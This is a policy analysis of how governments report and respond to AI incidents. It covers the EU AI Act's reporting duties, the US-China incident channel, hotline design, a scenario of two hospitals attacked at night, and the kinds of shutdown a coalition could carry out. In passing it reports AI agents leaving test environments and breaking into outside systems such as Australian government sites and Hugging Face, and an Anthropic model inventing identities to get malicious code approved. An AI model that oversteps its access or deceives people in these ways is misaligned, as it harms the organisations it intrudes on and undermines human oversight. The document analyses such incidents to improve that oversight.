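On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such behaviour. It is setting up a group of outside Australian experts to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, "It is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He promised immediate notice in future and said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which may reveal more past incidents.

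On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the incident. The third recommendation was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Headlines about mandatory reporting somewhat overstated this. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there is no rule or start date yet.

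Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator, compulsory reporting of security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). National standards due by the end of 2026 should set out how companies must notify the government. If they do, companies will have a duty to report to Canberra, but Australia will still need agreements with other countries to learn about incidents elsewhere.

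### The reporting duty in European law

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

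A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

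These deadlines apply to a first report. The company has to update it at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI's record under the Act is mixed. It quickly told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. A Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the site but would not say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI filed the report before the researchers published their findings.

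OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. The European Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, also notes that the EU AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

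The Act's definition of a serious incident is part of the problem. It covers only incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that copies a few internal files from a statistics website may not have caused any of these. The definition also excludes near misses, because they did not lead to harm.

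Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened in tests. The lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, think the Act therefore does not cover those incidents. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a model that accesses live government websites is plainly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act's definition of such testing was written with planned product trials in mind, so a court might not apply it to an accidental escape.

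The Commission is acting as if the Act does apply. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office has demanded detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in cybersecurity tests. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly support its position, because they treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run rather than its release.

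*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Australian case shows how easily an incident could fall outside the reporting requirement. It involved an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to sell, did no obvious serious harm, and happened outside the EU.

Even so, the law seems to have affected OpenAI's behaviour. The company told the EU about the Hugging Face incident within about two days, but took 30 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare incident. It had a legal duty to report and a known office to contact in the EU, but neither in Australia. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Hugging Face had already made its incident public, so OpenAI had good reason to hurry.

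The AI Office could also become a source of information for other coalition members. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that protects it. Norway, Canada and Australia could each negotiate an agreement, or the signatories of the Call could negotiate one together. They would then learn about American incidents without needing anything from the US government. But companies may report less to the AI Office if they expect thirty governments to read their reports.

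In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Foreign governments have no right to see those reports.

### Channels between governments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has produced a common form for incident reports. Its framework of February 2025 has 29 items, seven of them compulsory for anyone who uses the form. Without a common form, a Japanese report and a Spanish report on the same model may describe different things. The framework does not oblige anyone to report. The OECD's incident monitor relies on news stories, so it could not have picked up the Medicare case before Albanese's announcement.

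The OECD also collects risk-management reports from companies under a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published the first reports in April 2025. The reports describe how each company tests its models and decides what is safe. They are useful background for a small country that can't evaluate a frontier model, but the companies write the answers and nobody checks them.

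Governments have a separate channel for test results, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they launched in November 2024 to connect the public bodies that evaluate advanced models. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member, but Chinese research bodies have formed a loose counterpart.

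The network has mostly shared methods so far. Its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model, including how it behaves in different languages and performs as an agent. These exercises showed that small differences in set-up can change a score. If Kenya and Canada each report that a model "failed" a test, the reports mean little unless both gave the model the same tools and the same number of attempts.

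The United States' role in founding this network matters because the country has never signed the Call. Technical bodies can sometimes keep working together when their governments disagree about treaties. But the institutes have no power to demand a model or an incident report. They can share only what companies give them, and a company may attach conditions to its results.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the most direct promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Six governments and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta, which have both had incidents, did not. The text sets no deadlines and Australia did not sign it, so OpenAI's month-long wait before telling Australia would not clearly have broken any promise, even if OpenAI had signed a year earlier.

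In a letter in October, about 400 scientists asked for a registry of AI incidents. Unlike an alert, a registry keeps reports together so that someone can see a pattern, such as several companies' agents leaving their test environments in the same few months. Existing public databases depend largely on press coverage and voluntary submissions, which biases them towards dramatic events. A much better registry would have to accept confidential reports and reports of near misses.

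A coalition could start such a registry with the incident reports its members already hold. OpenAI's reports to the EU and Australia would have been good first entries. Incidents that companies don't disclose would be the bigger difficulty, because a registry can't count them. Outlook India notes that OpenAI at first chose not to disclose some of its incidents.

### The block on Britain's early access

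Test results are most useful before a model's release, while the developer can still fix a problem or hold the model back, so evaluators want early access. In 2026 the US government blocked Britain's AI Security Institute from getting early access to American models, then lifted the block in October.

Few foreign bodies were better placed than Britain's institute to avoid such a block. Britain set it up in 2023, gave it more money than most of its counterparts have, and reached voluntary agreements with the leading American developers. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Britain was not among the first signatories of the Call, so the block was probably not a punishment for joining it.

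A company can therefore keep its promise to a foreign evaluator only as far as its own government allows. The US government can use export controls to stop a company from keeping such a promise, as it showed with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign institute can't use a London court to make an American company break American law.

An evaluator that loses early access to models can still test them after release, but by then the results do little to prevent harm. Restoring early access does not make up for any release the evaluator missed.

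The US government could use the same power over incident reports, by classifying the details of a break-in or ordering a company not to discuss them abroad. It has not stopped OpenAI from reporting to Brussels or answering questions in Sydney, and American companies would probably resist an order that required them to break European law. A coalition should still store its own copies of reports and test results, since it may not be able to get them again.

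### Secrets and help for attackers

Companies and security experts have a serious objection to wide sharing. An incident report can reveal that an unreleased model exists, how a company trains it and which warning signs the company's monitors miss, and a competitor would pay for that information. An attacker would find more use in a report that lists the systems an agent entered.

Trade secrets are the easier obstacle to sharing incident reports. A first report can be limited to whose system the agent entered, when, what it took, and whom to call at the company, none of which would help a rival build a better model. The full record of every step an agent took, which Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wants companies to share, reveals much more to a rival, so fewer people should see it. OpenAI published a technical report on Hugging Face about six weeks after the intrusion, which suggests that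 a company can explain an incident in some detail without ruining its business.

The risk that attackers will steal shared reports is harder to dismiss. In October 2023 more than fifty cybersecurity experts objected to a draft EU law that would make companies report software flaws within 24 hours of learning that attackers were using them. The experts warned that dozens of agencies would then hold an up-to-date list of unrepaired flaws, which spies and criminals would try to steal. The EU kept the 24-hour requirement but allowed authorities to delay passing on a report when sharing it more widely would be risky.

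Governments can misuse reports too. Since 2021 Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has linked that rule to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. American and European agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. If China joined a sharing scheme, other members would hesitate to give it details of weaknesses they had not yet fixed, and China would have reason to be wary of them as well.

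Much of this risk comes from treating all reports alike. The victim needs the full details immediately to repair its systems. Other governments need to know that something happened and what signs to look for. Everyone else can wait until the repair is done to learn the lessons. Software companies have shared reports in roughly this way for years, and it would have suited the Australian case well.

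Attackers would also learn less from a shared report than the objection assumes. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, said after the Hugging Face break-in that similar attacks were possible with technology available well outside the frontier laboratories. The speed of sharing matters more. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that, according to Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation has shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If his figures are even close to right, a leaked report is more dangerous than it used to be, but so is leaving a report unread overnight.

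A duty to report incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them. OpenAI found the Australian access only because it reviewed its old training runs, and a company that expects a fine for each discovery has a reason not to do such reviews. American aviation faced the same problem. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. HeadTopics reports that Australia plans to give companies some similar protection if they report in time, though the government has not set the deadline.

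International aviation rules are also a model for deciding who should lead the investigation when an incident crosses borders. The country where an aircraft crashes leads, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft have a right to take part. Applied to AI, this would mean that Australia led an inquiry into an intrusion on its own websites, with American officials taking part. The United States and China both accept this arrangement for aircraft. American investigators helped China examine the crash of a Boeing 737 there in March 2022, but in 2025 China was still refusing to publish the full findings, citing national security.

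## Emergency communication channels

An emergency channel is meant for cases in which a night's delay does harm, such as a hospital that is losing its patient records and needs help within the hour. Most AI reporting rules allow days for a report, and OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread overnight. An emergency channel therefore needs several things that routine reporting can do without.

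### What an emergency channel needs

An emergency channel needs a named duty officer who is awake and on call, a named deputy, and a line that somebody tests. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in August 1963 as a teleprinter link. Operators tested it every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones.

A trigger is an event that obliges a state to send a message. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A rule like that lets a duty officer send the message without first asking a superior, who would have good reasons to delay.

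A message format is a fixed list of details the sender must provide. For an AI incident, it might cover which systems the agent entered, when it started, whether it is still active, and which network addresses the recipient should block. The nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1988 use agreed formats, which makes translation much faster.

Authentication proves that a message comes from the right government. AI makes this harder than it was in 1963, because an AI agent could imitate an official and send a false alarm or a false all-clear. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions an Anthropic model that invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Governments can exchange codes in advance and confirm each message over a second line that doesn't use the internet.

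Crisis communication between the United States and China has failed most often because one side did not answer. In April 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the US ambassador in Beijing tried for hours to reach a senior official by phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a hotline since 2008. If states had a duty to acknowledge each message within, say, 30 minutes, the sender would at least know that the warning had arrived.

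### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China had held one formal meeting on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024, and it led to no regular talks. On 7 September 2026, China's foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, as Shao and Feng (2026) reported in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held detailed talks in New York on 20 September, meeting for about eight hours, mostly on trade. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. A day later Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on an "incident line", according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first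 dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the same meeting as a first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations, but the article does not mention an incident line.

Both governments confirmed the agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, in slightly different words.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
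| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the difference is mostly cosmetic. It could still cause trouble if a duty officer had to decide whether a small, cheap model that had shut down a port counted as super intelligence.

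The published agreement commits the United States and China to set up a channel but omits nearly all the details needed to operate it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Neither government has said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

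Bessent says somewhat more specifically that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. By that description, the warning goes from the country where the model was built to the country it might harm. A government that finds an unknown agent in its power grid and asks the other government whether the agent is theirs has no clear right to an answer.

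Placing the channel within the trade talks is another weakness. Bessent and He can get a decision from their presidents, but neither a finance ministry nor a trade delegation runs a 24-hour security desk. Trade talks also break down, and a tariff dispute could end the AI channel when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate and crime. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. A line under that memorandum might last longer, though the military lines have the worst record of going unanswered.

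### What had happened by December

For a few weeks both sides sounded keen. A Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway", and Bessent said it might cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next dialogue for the 27th.

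On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through overseas data centres. China objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. The Chinese account in Global Times (2026) mentions neither the incident channel nor the dialogue.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the meeting included this agreement. By contrast, after Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments published it.

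As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the promised November dialogue took place, or that the channel is working. The dialogue was most likely delayed, since the governments had advertised it in advance and readily publicised other meetings. For example, officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm trade, and China's commerce ministry described the talks the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI dialogue may still have taken place without an announcement, because governments have reasons to keep a security line quiet. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and could set a new date there.

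### What would trigger a warning

Analysts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, disagree about how serious an incident should be before one side calls the other. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expects a low bar, and thinks a call would be likely if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital.

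Triolo's trigger would have been met repeatedly in 2026, given how many outside systems American agents got into, and officials who receive a warning every week soon stop treating it as urgent. Chan's trigger would be met less often but may come too late, because an intruder usually enters a hospital's network some time before anything stops working. Two grades of message would address both problems. An intrusion could require a written notice within a day, while harm to people or essential services could require a phone call.

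Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Her distinction would be hard to use as a trigger for alerting them, because nobody may know in the first hours which kind of incident it is. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, worries that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack because the two have no common criteria for giving notice.

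Governments can also only share information about incidents they know about. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to assess the reports. The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to do this. California's reports go to a state office, and audits under the White House accord go to company boards. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank's systems, the US government might learn of it from the Chinese government.

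China has stricter reporting rules on paper. Since November 2025 it has required operators of critical infrastructure to report major cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. But these rules mainly concern damage to the operator's own network, so they might not cover a Chinese developer whose AI agent broke into a foreign company.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Trump said at the time that a country in the lead does not "open it up", but a short first notice would disclose very little.

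### The countries outside the line

Emergency communication channels include the leading AI states and leave out the others, the reverse of most arrangements that middle powers have proposed. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in India's The Tribune, complains that the two powers have set up a private forum and that the other 191 UN members can only wait for news.

Those 191 countries still gain something from emergency channels. A war that started because China mistook a runaway American agent for an attack would hurt Japan and the Philippines too. The 191 countries would also benefit if a warning led a company to fix a fault in a model it sells everywhere.

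Governments outside the US-China channel get no warnings from it. As Bessent describes the channel, the Medicare break-in would not have triggered a message to anyone, because the model was American and the victim Australian. If the two powers promise each other confidentiality, an American official who learns of a dangerous Chinese model could find it harder to tell an ally. The Tribune columnist's main worry is that once Washington and Beijing have settled what counts as an "incident", other governments may be unable to change the definition. The columnist therefore wants India to push for its own definition now.

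The published wording on the US-China channel does not stop a coalition from building its own channel and trying to connect the two. A direct technical link is unlikely, since neither power would let thirty governments read its messages. A shared format is much easier. If the coalition's form had the same fields as the US-China form, an official in Washington could forward the relevant part in minutes. Each notice could have a short section that the recipient may pass to any threatened country and a longer one that stays between the two governments.

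Individual countries could also arrange their own direct lines. France got a link to Moscow in 1966 and Britain got one soon afterwards, both separate from the American one. Singapore, which signed the Call and has good relations with both powers, could ask each of them for a named contact and relay warnings to the other countries. This would depend on Singapore's goodwill and on both powers' willingness to let it pass their warnings on.

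### Three older notification systems

Other fields have tried notification systems with far more members. Their rules differ most in what a silent government owes.

| System | Trigger | Time limit | Duty to answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A release of radioactive material that could matter for another state's safety | "Forthwith" | Yes, promptly, to an affected member |
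| International Health Regulations, 2005 | An event that may become an international health emergency | 24 hours after the state has assessed it | Yes, a first reply within 24 hours |
| UN directory of cyber contacts, 2024 | None | None | None |
| US-China AI channel, 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

Governments wrote the nuclear convention because of Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden found fallout on their shoes on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet Union made its first public statement that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion. Governments adopted the convention five months later. It requires contact points to be available at all hours, and the United States, China and Russia have all joined it.

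Joining the convention has not guaranteed that states will be open about accidents. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium at levels too low to harm anyone there. No government reported an accident. In a 2019 paper, Olivier Masson and colleagues used the measurements and weather data to trace the release to the southern Urals, most probably to Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied it. The convention gave other governments no way to force an answer, but they could still identify the region because the wind had carried ruthenium to their monitoring stations. An AI agent working through rented servers leaves no comparable trail to its developer.

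The health system relies less on the affected state's honesty. Every member of the World Health Organization (WHO) has an office that must be reachable at all times. Officials decide whether to report an outbreak by asking four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

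Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO of a health event if it answers yes to any two of four questions about it. This test would be a good model for an AI trigger because a tired official can apply it without knowing the cause of the event. The WHO may also act on unofficial sources, such as news reports, and ask the government concerned to confirm them. It first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a local health authority's public notice on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January, a day after the deadline.

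The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after the government ordered its disease-control agency to stop working with the organisation. It is unclear whether the country still has any obligations under the Regulations. The WHO can still read American hospital data and medical journals, but it can no longer count on a reply to an urgent question. American officials, in turn, may miss confidential warnings about outbreaks elsewhere. California responded by joining the WHO's outbreak response network on its own in January. It might be an even more useful partner on AI, since most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there and already have to report to the state.

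The UN cyber directory, opened in May 2024, lists diplomatic and technical contacts whom governments can call about a serious incident. More than a hundred states have named contacts, and UN staff send test messages to check that they still respond. States are not obliged to join or to answer messages, which made joining easy. The directory is still useful at night, when finding the right person in a foreign ministry can take longer than the attack. A coalition could adopt a short agreement requiring its own members to acknowledge messages within a set time.

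### Two hospitals at night

Suppose that one night an AI agent disrupts a hospital in Norway and another in the Netherlands. The agent uses an American company's commercial model and runs on rented servers in Virginia. The coalition has a working emergency channel, but the United States has not joined it.

| Time in Oslo | What happens | Who the coalition can reach | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
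| 02:00 | A hospital in Bergen loses its patient records and switches to paper | The hospital's on-call technician | Nothing yet; it looks like a fault |
| 02:45 | A hospital in Utrecht has the same trouble and turns ambulances away | The health sector's security team in each country | An intruder is working faster than a person could |
| 03:15 | Norway sends an alert over the coalition channel | Duty officers in every member state | The Dutch intruder uses the same network addresses |
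| 03:45 | Analysts trace the addresses to Virginia | The hosting company's security desk | A customer rents the servers; the company won't name the customer |
| 04:30 | Norway asks the US government for help | Night desks at the US cybersecurity agency and the justice department | Officials have logged the request and asked the company to keep its records |
| 05:00 | The company suspends the servers, and the agent resumes from others | Security staff at the large AI developers, one by one | One says the agent isn't theirs; the others promise to look |
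| 08:00 | Ministers meet in Oslo and The Hague | The US embassies | Nobody can say whose agent it is, or whether it is an accident |

From 03:15, the coalition channel allows Finland and Canada to block the addresses before the agent tries their hospitals. Without it, Norway and the Netherlands might each spend the night on what looked like a local problem.

Americans can also be reached easily, since 02:00 in Oslo is eight in the evening in Washington and five in the afternoon in California. All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member to keep a contact point open day and night and lets one member ask another to preserve computer data. But the preserved data still has to be handed over, and a formal request for the customer's identity often takes months. American law lets a company disclose some records faster when lives are in danger, but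 doesn't oblige it to.

The response stops when the coalition needs to find out whose model the agent is using. Only the developer can match the intrusion to an account, and Norway has to call several companies that have no duty to answer. An American contact with a duty to respond could have asked them all at once, perhaps by 04:00. This would help only if the companies could search their records quickly. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare intrusion, although nobody had given it a date and a list of addresses to look for.

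The ministers also have no statement from the US government that this is not an American operation. They would probably assume it is not, since the US is an ally. If the servers were in China, they would be less sure that it was not a Chinese operation.

In that version, the records disappear at nine in the morning Beijing time, when Chinese officials are at their desks. China isn't a party to the Budapest Convention. In October 2025 it signed a newer UN convention against cybercrime, which has a similar round-the-clock network but needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Norway could call China's national computer emergency team, which works with foreign counterparts. It could also remind Beijing of a voluntary UN norm, accepted by both China and the United States in 2015, that a state should respond to appropriate requests to curb attacks from its territory on another country's critical infrastructure.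 A Chinese hosting company might still wait for official permission before giving Norway any records. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, the coalition would depend entirely on whoever controlled the machines.

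## Shutting down a model across borders

In the example of the two hospitals, a company suspended the servers an attacker had rented, and the agent resumed on other servers. The suspension stopped some running copies of the model, but the model itself was still available. "Shutdown" can mean at least six different acts. A coalition can carry out some of them within its members' territory without asking anyone else, but it has little power to carry out others when the developer is in a state outside the coalition.

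### Six kinds of shutdown

| Act | Who can physically do it | Whose law can require it | What a coalition can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | The developer or the data centre's operator | The developer's home state and the state where the data centre stands | Halt runs on its own soil |
| Forbid a release | The developer | The developer's home state | Keep the model off its own markets |
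| Block a service in one territory | The developer, internet providers and app stores | That territory's government | Nearly all of it, though users can get round a block |
| Withdraw a product from a market | The developer and companies that build on the model | That market's regulators | All of it, for sellers that obey the law |
| Stop running copies | Whoever controls the machines | The state where the machines are | Stop copies on its own soil |
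| Disable chips | The chips' owner, or the maker if it has built in a remote lock | The state where the chips are and the maker's home state | Cut the power to chips at home |

A block stops people in one country from reaching a service, while a withdrawal stops companies from supplying the model there, including inside other products. If Germany blocked an American chatbot's website, a clinic could still use the same model through a German company's dictation software. A withdrawal would also stop the company from supplying the model in that software.

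The developer's home government has the widest reach. In June, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for every user in the world. But that directive rested on export controls, which govern foreigners' access to technology, and no federal law deals specifically with halting a training run. The White House accord does not fill this gap, because its signatories only "believe" they "should" adopt controls, as a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. China has more power over releases at home, since a company must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public.

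Remote control of chips is still mostly an idea. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, lists chips that report on their own use among the technologies that do not yet exist at scale. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected remote controls in chips for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switch and should not have one. European governments also have reason to be cautious. An American company would probably control the switch and would have to obey American orders, so the US government could turn off data centres in Finland during a dispute.

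### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union, whose Commission signed the Call, has the clearest legal power of this kind in the coalition. Under the AI Act, the Commission can take five steps against a general-purpose model, though it doesn't always need all of them:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk (a danger of large-scale harm), it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so.
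3. It can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.
4. It can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine a developer that refuses.

Under the official text of the European Commission's *Article 93*, a request to reduce a systemic risk must be based on an evaluation. The text does not repeat that condition for withdrawing a model, so in an emergency the Commission could perhaps request a withdrawal without evaluating the model first, although a court would still want evidence.

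A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its turnover under the Act, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros. A company that earned more than that in Europe might decide to pay the fine rather than comply. Edwin Weijdema of the data-backup company Veeam expects that orders to stop using a system will hurt companies more than fines, and that corrective orders will be more common than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Veeam profits when customers worry about disruption, but he is probably right that corrective orders will come before large fines.

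Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission seems to have used only the early steps. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests dealt with security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. No restriction, withdrawal or recall appears to have followed by early December.

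The Commission may also lack the staff to act quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Even a well-staffed Commission would have power over the EU market, but not over a model abroad. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not customers pay, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer that obeyed a withdrawal order would stop supplying European customers, but it could keep running the model in Texas, sell it in Brazil and use it to help build its next model.

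The EU does not license models before release either, though it may get some warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding that a model passes the Act's computation threshold. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also evaluate a model before its release. It could then keep the model out of the EU from the first day, but customers elsewhere could still buy it.

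### A dangerous model served only from the absent state

Suppose an American company sells access to a model that runs only in Texas, and Norwegian evaluators find that it gives real help with making a biological weapon. Coalition members could order internet providers and app stores to block the service, and forbid local companies from building products on the model.

Italy's data-protection authority has twice tried to restrict a foreign AI service. OpenAI cut off Italian users in March 2023 after the authority ordered it to stop processing their data, and restored the service four weeks later with changes. In January 2025 the authority ordered a block on DeepSeek, which had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority's power worked much better on OpenAI, which wanted to stay in the Italian market.

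A block would be least effective against deliberate attackers, who are the coalition's main fear. Someone planning an attack from Oslo can use software that makes the connection appear to come from another country, and an attacker outside the coalition would not need it. Blocks work better against accidents. If the danger is that the model's agents will get out of the systems of the companies that use them, most German companies will willingly stop using them.

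Only the developer or the US government could close the service to everyone. Either could act quickly if it chose to, so the coalition's best first move is to give both the test results. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the Paris Call to shut down their own systems when something goes wrong, and a member could at least publicly press them to keep that promise. The US government used its powers in June for its own purposes, so the coalition can't assume it would use them at Norway's request. If the developer were Chinese, the coalition would need to persuade either the Chinese government or a company that has not made the Paris Call's promise.

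### An open-weight model that people have already downloaded

When Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, the weights of the model behind it were still free to download. Microsoft had added the model to its cloud service the day before the order, so customers could use it without sending anything to DeepSeek. Because so many others could run the model, DeepSeek itself could not have shut it down.

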